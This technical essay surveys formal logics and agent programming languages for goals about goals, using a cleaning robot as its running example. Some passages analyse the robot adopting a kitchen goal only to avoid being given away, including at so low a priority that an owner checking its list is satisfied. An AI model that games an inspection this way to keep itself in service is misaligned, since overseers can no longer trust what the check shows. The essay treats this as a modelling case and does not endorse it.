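The robot can acquire the goal of a clean kitchen when its owner asks, but it cannot want to acquire the goal this way. If it wanted her to ask, it would select only futures in which she does. It predicts a clean kitchen in all of these futures, so it would already have the goal.

The same thing happens with any other way of acquiring the goal. Under Herzig and Lorini's rule, GOAL F AGOAL p implies GOAL F BEL p. To prove this, let v be any world the robot selects now.

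1. In v, the robot selects v. By introspection and realism, its selected worlds in v are the same as its selected worlds now, and v is one of them.
2. Suppose event a happens next in v and leads to v′. The rule carries forward every selected world in which a happens, including v. So in v′ the robot selects v′.
3. By repeating step 2, at every later moment of v's history, the robot selects the world it is in.
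4. If GOAL F AGOAL p is true now, there is a moment in v when the robot has the achievement goal p. In every world it selects at that moment, it comes to believe p. By step 3, v itself is one of these worlds.
5. So the robot comes to believe p in v. Since v could be any selected world, GOAL F BEL p is true now.

If an agent has AGOAL AGOAL p, it lacks the achievement goal p, so it either already believes p or does not have GOAL F BEL p. The proof rules out the second possibility, so the agent believes p. AGOAL AGOAL p is therefore equivalent to BEL p ∧ GOAL F AGOAL p, and an agent can want to adopt an achievement goal only if it believes the goal is currently fulfilled.

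An agent can have the goal of adopting a goal it does not yet have. For example, a robot knows on Sunday that the kitchen is clean. In every future it selects, guests cook on Monday and leave the kitchen dirty, and on Tuesday the robot mops and sees the clean floor. In those futures, it has the achievement goal of a clean kitchen on Monday evening, so on Sunday it has the goal of having that goal.

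*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) models maintenance goals in much the same way. Each agent has a fixed set of goals, and its goal base contains those that are not currently satisfied. A goal leaves the goal base when the agent achieves it and returns when something undoes the result. The robot's goal base changes on Monday, but its fixed set does not. The window-cleaning robot wants a new goal added to its fixed set.

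Step 3 has a more general consequence, GOAL G(GOAL φ → φ), which means that in every future the robot selects, it gets everything it will ever want there. The robot may later fail to get what it wants, but it cannot select a future in which this happens. The window-cleaning robot needs to select such futures, because it wants the kitchen on its list but does not mind if the floor stays dirty. In some of the futures it selects, it should have the goal of a clean floor without the floor being clean.

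The rule also restricts what the robot can expect. Suppose a technician tells it that tomorrow's software update will give it the goal of a clean garage. If the robot believes this, realism makes having the goal tomorrow one of its present goals, and the proof then yields GOAL F BEL g, where g stands for "the garage is clean". Unless the robot believes that the garage is already clean, it has the goal today, so the update is unnecessary. Even designers with no interest in second-order goals therefore have a reason to doubt the rule.

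The robot also cannot aim to keep an achievement goal forever. It could keep the goal only if it never came to believe that the kitchen is clean, and by step 3 it cannot select a future in which it has the goal and never believes this. It can, however, aim to keep GOAL F p, which remains true after the kitchen is clean.

### Which assumption has to go

The proof depends on the following assumptions.

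| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| realism and negative introspection, or axiom 5 for goals | ensures that the robot selects v in v |
| each world has a single future | makes the later moments of v one history |
| no learning for choice | keeps v selected as events happen |
| introspection of achievement goals and axiom D for belief | turns AGOAL AGOAL p into ¬AGOAL p ∧ GOAL F AGOAL p |
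| Herzig and Lorini's definition of AGOAL | turns the result into BEL p |

Changing the definition does not help much. With Cohen and Levesque's definition and the same rule for events, GOAL F AGOAL p implies GOAL F p. A robot that wants to adopt the goal then need not believe that the kitchen is clean, but it must not believe that the kitchen is dirty, even though the window-cleaning robot may know that it is.

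Giving up introspection would allow the formula to be true of robots that are mistaken about their goals, but the window-cleaning robot is not mistaken. Giving up realism would allow the robot to select worlds it believes are not actual, but its wish is realistic, since it could acquire the goal tomorrow. In Herzig and Lorini's system, either change would also require giving up axiom 5 for goals, which they assume separately.

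The assumption to drop is no learning. It makes sense for belief when an agent observes that an event has happened and learns nothing else, because the agent should not then come to believe anything it did not already expect to be true after the event. But a decision can change which worlds an agent selects without giving it any new information. The robot may have selected both worlds in which it cleans the kitchen and worlds in which it does not, and then settle on the former. Under no learning, it cannot do this by its own action, because that action happens in every selected world and so rules none of them out. Afterwards, the robot has the achievement goal p only if it already had that goal or believed p.

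Suppose instead that the robot can make a decision, d, that narrows its selection. It believes the kitchen is dirty and thinks three futures are possible.

| Future | What happens | Before d | After d |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | the robot makes decision d, mops and sees the clean floor | selected | selected |
| f2 | the robot makes decision d, its motor fails and the kitchen stays dirty | selected | possible, not selected |
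| f3 | a technician takes the robot away before it decides, and the kitchen stays dirty | possible, not selected | ruled out |

Before the decision, the robot lacks the achievement goal p because it never sees a clean kitchen in f2, which makes GOAL F BEL p false. In both f1 and f2, it makes the decision and then selects only f1, so it has the achievement goal from that moment. GOAL F AGOAL p is therefore true before the decision, and so is AGOAL AGOAL p, although the robot believes that the kitchen is dirty.

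Realism and introspection hold throughout if the robot has the same selection in all the futures it thinks possible at a given moment. Its beliefs still follow Herzig and Lorini's rule. The no-forgetting condition also holds, because the decision only removes worlds from the selection. The robot's existing achievement goals survive the decision, since the proof of persistence uses the no-forgetting condition and not the no-learning condition.

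In f2 the robot has the goal and fails to achieve it. No learning would have kept f2 in the selection after the decision, and the robot would not have acquired the goal.

Narrowing the set of selected futures can add a goal only if that goal is compatible with those the robot already has. If the kitchen stayed dirty in every selected future, perhaps because the robot had promised to leave it that way for a photographer, the robot would have to bring back futures it had set aside to adopt the goal of a clean kitchen. It would then lose the goal of keeping its promise, and the no-forgetting condition would fail too. *Intentions and Assignments*, by Lorini, Dastani and colleagues (2009), defines operations that directly change an agent's choices, including generating and reconsidering an intention. An agent that can perform such an operation as one of its actions can plan to adopt a goal.

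Other theories use a priority rule to change an agent's goals. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015) describes work by Shapiro and colleagues in which an agent adopts a new goal unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The agent can thus acquire a new goal without being surprised, but the rule does not specify whether the agent wanted to acquire it.

### Wanting to adopt, expecting to adopt and conditional goals

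BEL F AGOAL p means that an agent expects to adopt p as a goal. Without the no-learning assumption, the robot can expect tomorrow's update to give it the garage goal without having that goal today. By realism, it then also has GOAL F AGOAL g, and since it lacks the garage goal now, AGOAL AGOAL g is true. This last formula holds both for a robot that is trying to acquire the goal and for one that would prevent the update if it could.

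One remedy is to add ¬BEL F AGOAL p, which requires that the robot not already expect to adopt the goal. The robot in the three-futures example meets this condition because it never acquires the goal in f3. Another remedy is Herzig and Lorini's final definition of intention, which requires the agent to believe that nobody else, including nature, will bring about the result. The technician will give the robot the garage goal, so the robot does not intend to adopt it. In f1 and f2 the robot acquires the kitchen goal only through its own decision, so it can intend to adopt that goal.

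Neither remedy excludes side effects. Suppose the kitchen is clean and the robot plans to cook dinner, which will dirty the kitchen and make the robot want it clean again. The owner may still cancel the dinner, so the robot is not certain that it will adopt this goal. Nobody else would make a mess, so nobody else will cause the robot to adopt it. The robot therefore passes both tests, even though its only aim is dinner. The selected worlds contain both the dinner and the new goal, but nothing in them shows which was the reason for selecting them.

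Having a conditional goal also differs from wanting to adopt a goal. A robot that will clean if its owner asks has the goal [a] F BEL p, where a is her request. This goal is about requests and floors, not about the robot's own goals, and the robot may have no preference about whether she asks. Under no learning, whatever an agent wants after an unsurprising event, it already wanted on condition that the event happened, so every goal it gains from such an event comes from a conditional goal.

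| Robot | Expects to adopt the goal | Has the goal of adopting it | Has the goal of success if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleans if its owner asks | no | no | yes |
| may decide to adopt the kitchen goal (f1 to f3) | no | yes | no |
| knows that the update will add the garage goal, but not whether the garage will get clean | yes | yes, by realism | no |

In the second row, the event is the robot's decision. The robot does not have the goal that the kitchen become clean if it makes the decision, because it has also selected f2. It wants to become a robot that aims at a clean kitchen, which does not commit it to any view about the kitchen in the meantime.

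An agent can also regain a goal that it had set aside. In Shapiro and colleagues' work, an agent that once thought a goal impossible takes it up again after revising its beliefs. In Khan and Lespérance's *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, an agent keeps low-priority goals that conflict with its other goals or with what it knows, but these goals are inactive. If the window-cleaning robot had the kitchen as an inactive goal, it could want that goal to become active, perhaps by getting a more important goal out of the way. That would be a goal about a goal, but one the robot already had.

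## Adopting a goal as an action the agent can plan

In the example with three futures, the robot acquires a goal by making a decision, which the logic treats as another event. Several formal languages give agents an action for acquiring a goal, usually called *adopt*, and another for getting rid of one, *drop*. An agent with these actions can change its goals, but whether it can also aim to change them depends on what the language allows a goal to be about.

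### The GOAL language

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* introduces the programming language GOAL (Goal-Oriented Agent Language). Earlier agent programming languages mostly treated a goal as a task to carry out, such as mopping. Like agent logics, GOAL treats a goal as a state to bring about, such as a clean kitchen.

A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, both of which are sets of propositional formulas. BEL φ is true if the belief base entails φ, and GOAL φ is true if φ is in the goal base. The beliefs must be consistent, and the goal base must meet three conditions:

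- The agent does not already believe any of its goals.
- Each goal is consistent by itself, although two goals may conflict.
- Whatever follows from a goal is also a goal, unless it is something the agent already believes.

The agent's program is a set of rules, each with a condition on beliefs and goals and an action that the agent may perform when the condition holds. Most actions update the belief base, but two change the goal base directly:

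- adopt(φ) adds φ and all its consequences, except those the agent already believes. The agent can perform it only if φ is consistent and not already believed.
- drop(φ) removes every goal that entails φ. The agent can always perform it.

A goal also disappears once the agent believes the goal has been achieved. This policy is called blind commitment because, unless the programmer uses `drop`, the agent gives up a goal for no other reason.

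The paper's own example is a shopping agent that starts out with the goal of buying two books, so its program never uses adopt. The robot does need it. Suppose it has two rules:

- BEL asked ∧ ¬GOAL p → adopt(p)
- BEL ¬p ∧ GOAL p → mop

| Step | Belief base | Goal base |
|---|---|---|
| start | ¬p | empty |
| the robot hears its owner ask for a clean kitchen | ¬p, asked | empty |
| adopt(p) | ¬p, asked | p and its consequences |
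| mop | p | empty |

Mopping also has to delete "asked" from the belief base. Otherwise the robot would adopt the goal again the next time the kitchen got dirty, without a new request.

If the owner changes her mind before the robot starts mopping, the robot can perform drop(p), but this does not restore the original goal base. Let g stand for "the garage is clean", and suppose the robot has no belief either way about g. When it adopted p, it also adopted p ∨ g, the goal that the kitchen or the garage be clean. This goal does not entail p, so drop(p) leaves it in place. Only drop(true) removes all such leftover goals in a single action, and it removes every other goal too.

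### Whether a GOAL agent can aim to adopt a goal

This language cannot express a second-order goal. Formulas in the goal base, the φ in adopt(φ), and the formula inside GOAL in a rule's condition must all be propositional, so they cannot contain BEL or GOAL, which excludes conditions such as GOAL GOAL p. The robot can adopt p, and its rules can check whether p is a goal, but it cannot have the goal of adopting p. In the run above, it adopts p by following a rule, and nothing in its mental state represents a wish to have that goal.

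Leaving out nested beliefs does not reduce what the language can express, because the KD45 axioms make them redundant. This argument does not extend to goals, since the language's goal operator does not obey axiom K. The language therefore cannot express GOAL GOAL p, even through a simpler equivalent.

A programmer can get around the restriction with a new propositional letter. Let k stand for "the kitchen is on the robot's list". The window-cleaning robot starts with k as a goal and has these rules:

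- GOAL k ∧ ¬GOAL p → adopt(p)
- GOAL p ∧ ¬BEL k → insert k into the belief base
- ¬GOAL p ∧ BEL k → delete k from the belief base

The robot adopts p, notices that it has done so and comes to believe k. Because k is now achieved, the robot loses it as a goal, while the kitchen is still dirty and p is still a goal. This is how a second-order goal should behave. However, only the programmer's rules connect k with the goal base. Without the third rule, the robot would still believe that the kitchen was on its list after p was no longer a goal.

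The restriction on adopt also applies to the workaround. A robot that believes the kitchen is clean cannot adopt p as a goal until someone makes a mess. In Herzig and Lorini's logic, by contrast, an agent can want to adopt an achievement goal only if it believes the goal is currently fulfilled.

### Reasons for adopting and dropping goals

Rules such as "if asked, adopt p" give the robot a reason to change its goals. *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues, 2005) collects such reasons from earlier work and formalizes several of them.

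| Change | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| drop | the agent believes it has achieved the goal | the kitchen is clean |
| drop | a failure condition that the designer attached to the goal has come true | an egg meant to be served sunny side up is now scrambled |
| drop | the agent believes the goal is unachievable | no possible future contains a clean kitchen |
| drop | the reason for having the goal has gone | the workshop that was the reason for a trip to New York has been cancelled |
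| adopt | an abstract goal | to be law-abiding, the agent aims to keep to the speed limit |
| adopt | a desire | an agent that has gone without food aims to eat |
| adopt | a norm, an obligation or another agent's request | the owner asks for a clean kitchen |
| adopt | the new goal is part of a larger one | an agent that wants both rooms clean aims at a clean kitchen |
| adopt | the new goal is a landmark on the way to another | to get from Utrecht to New York, the agent aims to be at Schiphol airport |

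Some of these are much easier to program than others. To find out whether a goal is unachievable, the agent would have to examine all its possible futures, so in practice it might look only a few steps ahead or consider only futures that its own plans could produce. A failure condition avoids this search because the designer has already worked out what makes the goal unachievable, such as scrambling an egg that the goal requires whole.

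Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write most of these reasons as rules and interpret each rule in two ways. On one interpretation, applying the rule changes the stored list of goals. If a request puts p on the list, p stays there after the owner withdraws the request, unless another rule removes it. On the other, the stored list does not change, and the rule helps determine which goals the agent counts as having at each moment. The robot then has the goal p as long as the request stands and the robot does not believe the kitchen is clean. A goal disappears automatically when the reasons for it do, but it can also come and go repeatedly as the agent's beliefs change.

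Computing goals afresh solves a problem in the GOAL language. Suppose the robot aims at p ∧ g and believes p, that the kitchen is clean, so p is not a separate goal. Then guests cook, and the robot comes to believe that the kitchen is dirty. The conditions on the goal base now require p to be a goal again, but a belief update in GOAL can only remove goals. If the robot instead computes its goals from the stored formula p ∧ g, p becomes a goal again as soon as the robot stops believing it.

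On this second interpretation, though, the agent gets the goal when the rule's condition becomes true, without performing an act of adoption. A robot that wanted to have the goal could at most try to make the condition true, for example by getting its owner to ask, and the goal of being asked is a first-order goal.

None of the reasons in the table is that the agent wants to have the goal. The language could not express this reason directly, because it does not allow BEL and GOAL to be nested either. A designer could come closest by creating an abstract goal called "want a clean kitchen" and a rule that derives p from it, but abstract goals in this framework are just names. Like k, the name would be connected with the robot's goals only through the rule.

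Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* gives an agent a "motivation library" of rules for adopting goals based on its beliefs. Under one rule, a cleaning robot that is not busy may adopt the goal that the room not be dirty if the room is dirty. The rule also specifies a failure condition and the task that should achieve the goal. An agent in their language can adopt a goal only if it has a relevant plan for it. This requirement makes sense for goals that the agent is supposed to achieve, but it would prevent a window-cleaning robot with no plans for kitchens from adopting the one goal that would keep it in the house.

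### Prioritized goals in the situation calculus

The situation calculus is a language for reasoning about actions and their effects. A situation is the result of a sequence of actions that starts from an initial situation. Khan and Lespérance add paths, which are infinite sequences of situations, each reached from the one before by an action that is possible in that earlier situation. A goal is a condition on a whole path, such as that the kitchen becomes clean at some point or that the battery never runs flat.

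The agent's goals form a ranked list with one goal, possibly a conjunction, at each level. Level 0 has the highest priority. Each level corresponds to a set of paths, and φ is a *prioritized goal* at that level if it holds on every path in the set. Prioritized goals may conflict with one another, and the agent may know that some are impossible.

The agent computes its *chosen goals*, which serve as intentions, from this list. It starts with all the paths that begin in a situation it thinks possible. It then goes down the list, keeping only the paths that satisfy the goal at each level. If a goal would leave no paths, the agent skips that level and the goal is inactive.

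In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants, in order of priority, always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point and always to be happy. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with both other goals, so it pursues wealth and happiness. When it goes bankrupt, always being rich becomes impossible, so the PhD becomes active and happiness becomes inactive. The agent stops pursuing happiness even though it has neither dropped this goal nor found it impossible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that chosen goals are therefore less persistent than intentions in Bratman's sense.

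The list changes through actions:

- adopt(φ, n) puts φ at level n and moves the goals at that level and below down by one. It is possible only if φ is not already a prioritized goal at any level.
- drop(φ) clears every level at which φ is a prioritized goal. It is possible only if there is such a level.
- Any other action removes the paths on which it does not happen next and moves the remaining paths forward one step.

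Suppose the robot knows that the kitchen is dirty and that it has only enough detergent for either the kitchen or the windows.

| Action | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Goals the robot pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | battery never flat | clean windows | none | battery, windows |
| the owner asks for a clean kitchen | battery never flat | clean windows | none | battery, windows |
| adopt(F p, 1) | battery never flat | clean kitchen | clean windows | battery, kitchen |
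| the robot mops | battery never flat | none | clean windows | battery |

After the robot adopts the mopping goal, the windows stay on the list as an inactive goal. If the owner cancels her request before the robot mops, drop(F p) clears level 1 and the robot returns to the windows without having to adopt that goal again. If the robot mops, the level 1 goal is satisfied whatever happens next, so the robot does not need to drop it.

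The agent should not drop F p once the kitchen is clean. At that point F p is true on every path at every level, because F includes the present. F p therefore counts as a prioritized goal at every level, and drop(F p) would remove every goal on the list, including the one about the battery. Khan and Lespérance do not mention this consequence of their definition.

Their condition on adopt causes a related problem. After the bankruptcy, level 0 contains no paths, because the agent cannot go bankrupt and always be rich on the same path. Every formula then holds on all the paths at that level, so every formula already counts as a prioritized goal, and the agent cannot adopt anything new until it drops the goal of being rich. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020), a later version of the theory, avoids this by letting an agent adopt any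 goal as long as it places the goal below a parent goal that it already has.

### Adoption as the content of a goal

An agent in this framework can have the goal "at some point I have adopted p", because that is a condition on paths. Khan and Lespérance show how to write the goal of doing one action and then another. Since adopt is an action, the same pattern can be used to write the goal of performing adopt(F p, 1).

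A goal to adopt F p is a goal to perform an action. The corresponding second-order goal is to have F p as a goal, however that comes about. If PGOAL φ means that φ is a prioritized goal at some level, this second-order goal is F PGOAL F p. The two goals differ because an agent can acquire a goal without performing adopt. Suppose a robot's goal is that if the doorbell rings next, the kitchen gets clean afterwards. When the doorbell rings, the robot is left with the goal F p, where p means that the kitchen is clean, even though it hasn't performed adopt.

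A robot can have the goal F PGOAL F p without having the goal F p. Suppose F PGOAL F p is the only item on the list, at level 0. Level 0 then contains every path on which the robot at some point has the goal of a clean kitchen, including paths on which it adopts the goal and the kitchen stays dirty forever. F p is false on some of these paths, so it is not a goal. The no-learning principle excluded such cases in Herzig and Lorini's logic, but here adopt brings in a new set of paths regardless of what the agent wanted before.

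The window-cleaning robot can therefore plan to satisfy its wish:

1. It has the goal F PGOAL F p at level 0, and F p is not on its list.
2. It performs adopt(F p, 5), which puts the kitchen at level 5.
3. It has now achieved the goal at level 0, although the kitchen is still dirty.
4. Whether it ever cleans the kitchen depends on whether this is compatible with its higher-priority goals.

The robot could give the kitchen goal such a low priority that the goal never became active, which would still satisfy an owner who only checks whether the kitchen is on the list. A robot that wanted the goal to motivate it would need a stronger second-order goal, that F p be among its *chosen* goals at some point. These two second-order goals resemble Frankfurt's distinction between wanting to have a desire and wanting it to be one's will, although a chosen goal need not lead to action.

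The theory can also represent why the robot adopts the kitchen goal. Khan and Lespérance suggest storing a subgoal as a conjunction with the goal it serves. If the robot adopts the kitchen goal to stay in the house, dropping the goal of staying also removes the kitchen goal. The selected worlds in the previous section could not record which goal was the reason for another.

F PGOAL F p concerns the future, but aiming to have a goal now can still be equivalent to having it. In Khan and Lespérance's example, the agent has the same goals in every initial situation, and the rules for changing goals ensure that it has the same goals in any two situations with the same history of actions. Every path on the robot's list starts in a situation with the actual history, so PGOAL F p is true at the start of all these paths or of none. If every level contains at least one path, PGOAL PGOAL F p is therefore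 equivalent to PGOAL F p, and the robot cannot aim to have a goal *now* that it lacks. A modeller could allow this by letting the agent's goals differ between initial situations, since a prioritized goal may be one that the agent knows is impossible.

Because adopt takes a formula as its argument, the theory has to encode formulas as objects it can refer to, and Khan and Lespérance assume such an encoding. For the robot to adopt the second-order goal by performing adopt(F PGOAL F p, 0), the encoding has to cover formulas that mention goals.

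### Changing goals at another agent's request

Khan and Lespérance describe earlier work by Shapiro and colleagues in which an agent adopts whatever goal another agent requests and keeps it until the requester cancels the request. It keeps the goal even after learning that the goal is impossible, and its goals then become inconsistent. In a later version by Shapiro and Brewka, the agent drops goals it believes are impossible.

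*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) replaces the adopt and drop actions with a single request action. The agents are cooperative, so a requested goal goes to level 0 and all other goals move down. In the paper's example, a rescue drone intends to visit a certain location on the way to its destination. A controller tells it that there is a thunderstorm at that location and asks it to visit another one instead. The drone gives up the original stop, which is now impossible, and intends to make the new one. The theory identifies the request as the cause of this intention, and so as part of the explanation of the drone's route.

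To describe causes of this kind, Khan extends the language so that an intention can be about another intention. The language can then state that the robot intends, at some point, to intend that the kitchen get clean. Without an adopt action, the robot has to get the intention to have a clean kitchen from someone else, and it can aim for its owner to ask. On some of the paths it selects, she may ask and the kitchen may still stay dirty, so wanting to be asked does not commit the robot to a clean kitchen. Khan describes requests as addressed to another agent, but the axioms do not rule out a request to oneself, which would amount to adopting a goal at top priority.

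Agents do not always do what others ask, so De Giacomo and Lespérance model a wider range of responses, using a psychological theory developed for family therapy. Suppose a robot wants to clean the kitchen or the windows, and its owner proposes the kitchen or the garage. The robot's response depends on whether it accepts each of four things: what both of them want, what only the robot wants, what only the owner wants, and what neither has mentioned. This gives sixteen possible styles of response. A robot that accepts only what both want will clean the kitchen. One that simply accepts its owner's proposal will clean the kitchen or the garage, and a contrary one might reject all three options and do something else. In the formal theory, each style is a short program in which the robot performs a drop action and then an adopt action.

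Both sides' proposals must satisfy a condition that rules out goals about how the robot's own goals will change over the next two steps. If the owner proposed that the robot acquire the kitchen goal in its next step, that step would be in the past by the time the robot had performed the drop and the adopt, and the proposal would no longer mean the same thing. De Giacomo and Lespérance note that the condition only simplifies their definitions and theorems and is not essential. They use it only because their language, unlike the GOAL language, can express goals about the agent's own goals.

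## Where agent architectures put goals about goals

An agent's architecture is how its program is divided into parts and what each part can read and change. If the agent can adopt and drop goals, some part of the program must decide when to do so. The designer can write fixed rules for changing the goal base, a separate manager can monitor and edit it, or the agent can have goals about its goal base and use its planner to work out how to achieve them.

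The same task can show how these designs differ. At noon, the window-cleaning robot is upstairs with two goals: to clean the windows and to stay in the house. It learns that its owner will read the robots' goal lists at six and give away any robot whose list doesn't include the kitchen. The robot can add or remove cleaning goals only while it is on its charger in the hall. The owner may cancel the inspection. None of the pseudocode below comes from a real system.

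### Fixed rules

```
rules:
  if inspection_due and on_charger and clean_kitchen not in goals:
      adopt(clean_kitchen)
  if inspection_cancelled and on_charger and clean_kitchen in goals:
      drop(clean_kitchen)

repeat:
  update beliefs
  apply every rule whose condition holds
  carry out the next step of a plan for some goal in goals
```

This robot can plan how to clean a kitchen, but it cannot plan to acquire the goal of cleaning one. At noon neither rule applies, because the robot is upstairs. If its battery runs low before six, it goes down to charge, adopts the kitchen goal and keeps its place in the house. Otherwise its owner gives it away. The program does not connect the first rule with the goal of staying in the house, so the robot has no reason to go downstairs to add the kitchen goal to its list. A designer who foresees the problem can add a rule that sends it to the charger,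 but the next obstacle will need another rule.

A log of the rules would show that the robot adopted the kitchen goal because an inspection was due, but not why an inspection is a reason to adopt it, which only the designer knew. The robot cannot revise the rules, but the second rule lets it revise its list of goals after a cancellation. That rule removes the kitchen goal even if the owner has separately asked for a clean kitchen.

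The general goal architecture in *Goals in Agent Systems* comes closest to this design, although its formal rule for adopting a goal has no condition on when the agent does so. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues put every goal the agent might adopt into its goal base at start-up. Adopting a goal gives it the status "suspended" and an empty plan. Conditions attached to the goal then determine when the agent activates, suspends or drops it. For example, the agent activates a reactive maintenance goal for a clean kitchen when it believes the kitchen is dirty, suspends it once the kitchen is clean again, and never drops it.

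All these conditions test the agent's beliefs, not its goals. The steps of a plan can change the agent's beliefs but cannot adopt a goal, so if the robot had the goal of having the kitchen on its list, no plan could achieve it. A plan could still affect which of the adopted goals are active. Suppose the kitchen goal becomes active when the robot believes that an inspection is due. A plan step that inserted this belief would activate the goal even if no inspection was due, but the robot would then have given itself a false belief.

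The paper's definition of a goal covers more than its architecture supports. A goal is any set of preferred courses of events that an agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about, and these can include changes inside the agents. A course of events in which the kitchen enters the robot's goal base fits this definition. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be feasible to give an agent the means to pursue everything that counts as a goal, and second-order goals are an example.

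Fixed rules can be less crude than the two above. In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason object to systems that generate a goal when some quantity crosses a threshold. A robot that recharges only when its battery falls below 50 percent has no reason to recharge at 90 percent, even if it is idle beside its charger. Wassel and Thomason instead represent desires as default rules, which apply unless a stronger rule overrides them. One such rule makes a higher charge desirable whenever the battery is not full, and the rule's priority rises as the charge falls.

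The system also has "metarules", which derive desires from other desires. If an agent wants to do something that requires a resource, it also wants the resource, with the same priority. A robot that wants to mop therefore wants detergent. The metarules do not produce second-order goals, because a derived desire, such as the one for detergent, is not about the desire it comes from.

Default rules can fail to produce compromises. Wassel and Thomason describe a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake as much as he wants to keep to his diet. The rules allow him to choose either, but they do not lead him to a low-calorie dessert, because he has no prior desire for one. Wassel and Thomason leave this as an open problem.

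### A manager above the goal base

Wassel and Thomason mention Hawes's distinction between generating goals and managing them, that is, selecting which generated goals may influence behaviour. A program can do both in a separate layer.

```
manager:
  score every set of known goals by how well the robot would do with it
  best = the set with the highest score
  if on_charger: goals = best

worker:
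  carry out the next step of a plan for some goal in goals

repeat:
  update beliefs
  run manager
  run worker
```

At noon, the manager calculates that the robot would do better with the kitchen on its list, because the robot would then stay in the house. If the inspection is cancelled, the scores change and the manager removes the kitchen the next time the robot is on its charger, unless the goal is worth having for another reason. The manager needs no separate rule for each event. The robot can also explain the change by comparing the scores, although this explains little unless the program can show how it calculated them.

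The manager still cannot get the robot downstairs, because it edits the list but does not plan, and the worker, which does plan, has no goal about the list. A designer could let the manager give the worker the goal of being on the charger. The manager would then need information about what its own edits require, and with enough of that information it would become a second planner.

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) specifies in detail what a manager's commands could do. A goal starts as pending and can become active or suspended. A maintenance goal also has a monitoring state, in which the agent checks a condition without acting on it. Dropping a goal stops its plans at once, while aborting it lets the agent clean up first. In the paper's example, a Mars rover notifies mission control before it abandons an experiment. When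 the rover resumes a suspended goal, it either checks and reactivates the old plans or starts again, since the world may have changed.

One of the rover's maintenance goals is to keep its battery at 10 percent or more. If the charge falls below that level, the rover adopts the goal of reaching 30 percent. If it only predicts that the charge will fall below 10 percent, it adopts the goal of reaching 60 percent. The maintenance goal is a first-order goal because its content is a charge level, though it is easy to mistake for a goal about goals, since it produces other goals. The designer has fixed both of those goals.

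Harland and colleagues leave out how an agent generates its goals and why it decides to suspend or resume one. A fixed rule, a manager or a planner could make these decisions, and the life-cycle would work the same way. An agent that decides to suspend a goal g adds the formula suspend(g) to its beliefs, and the life-cycle then suspends g. Plans in their language can include steps that add beliefs, so a step that added suspend(g) should have the same effect as a decision to suspend g. If so, the agent could plan some of its goal changes.

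In this life-cycle, any change in a goal's state takes precedence over carrying out plans, so the rover does not continue with a plan for a goal it has just decided to drop. But a manager that kept suspending and reactivating goals could keep the rover from doing anything.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, derive the manager's scores from motivations, which they define as desires or preferences that can lead an agent to generate goals. Unlike a goal, a motivation does not describe a state to achieve. Greed, for instance, might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Their example is a factory robot with three motivations. Achievement makes it fit tyres to cars, hunger makes it recharge when its power is low, and self-preservation makes it pause when it is about to overheat.

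In Luck and d'Inverno's model, an agent has a repository of known goals. A function scores each set of these goals by how much satisfying it would serve the agent's motivations, given the goals the agent already has. The agent then adds the highest-scoring set to its current goals. It cannot invent goals outside the repository. The formal rule only adds goals, although Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot that replaces its goal of fitting tyres with one of recharging.

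This function would not help the window-cleaning robot, because it measures the benefit of *satisfying* goals. A clean kitchen doesn't benefit the robot, so the kitchen goal scores nothing and stays off the list. The manager in the pseudocode instead scores the benefit of *having* goals. Without this small change to the specification, a manager cannot identify a goal that is worth having but not worth achieving.

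Managing goals takes time that the agent could spend pursuing them. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) therefore treats the scheduling of deliberation as a separate topic, alongside assessing motives and planning. Its test domain is a robot nursemaid. If one child is in danger while the robot is weighing another child's request for a toy, something has to interrupt its deliberation.

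### Meta-level goals in Jadex

Agents in Jadex, a platform for programming BDI agents, can have "meta goals". *Interface IMMetaGoal*, a documentation page for an early version of Jadex, gives their purpose as selecting among applicable plans, although the name suggests goals about goals. The page lists meta goals as a kind of query goal, which is a goal of finding something out.

Suppose the robot has two plans for cleaning windows, one with a sponge and one with a squeegee. A meta goal would be to find out which to use. The robot's goal is still clean windows, whichever plan it uses. *Jadex*, a short overview of the platform, likewise describes "meta-level reasoning" as the process of choosing which plan to try for a goal. If the sponge plan fails, the robot can repeat the process and try the squeegee.

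A Jadex plan may consist entirely of subgoals, so choosing a plan can indirectly determine which subgoals the robot adopts. But a meta goal is about which plan to use, not whether to have a goal, so it is not a second-order goal.

Jadex handles the goals themselves through a life-cycle. As van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe it, an adopted goal can be an option, active or suspended. A suspended goal has to become an option before the agent can activate it. If a Jadex robot had the kitchen as a suspended goal, the life-cycle would control whether that goal became active, and the meta goals would be used only once there were plans to choose from.

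### Goals about goals in the goal base

The remaining design treats the goal list as part of the world the robot plans for. The formula listed(g) means that g is in the robot's goal base.

```
goals = {clean_windows, stay_in_house}

actions, besides driving, mopping and so on:
  adopt(g): makes listed(g) true
  drop(g):  makes listed(g) false
  (if g is a cleaning goal, both require on_charger)

repeat:
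  update beliefs, reading listed(g) directly from goals
  find a plan for the goals, using any of the actions
  carry out the first step of the plan
```

On the inspection task, the program runs as follows:

1. The robot believes that it will stay in the house only if the kitchen is on its list at six. It adopts the subgoal listed(clean_kitchen), which is a second-order goal.
2. The planner finds that adopt(clean_kitchen) would achieve this subgoal and that the action requires the charger.
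3. The robot drives down to its charger and adopts the kitchen goal.
4. The planner now treats a clean kitchen as a goal like any other, and the robot mops when it has time.

This is the only one of the three robots that goes downstairs to change its list. It can also explain that it drove to the charger to adopt the kitchen goal, and that it adopted that goal to stay in the house. The GOAL language needed extra rules to keep the robot's beliefs about its list accurate. Here the program reads listed(g) directly from the goal base, so those beliefs cannot go out of date.

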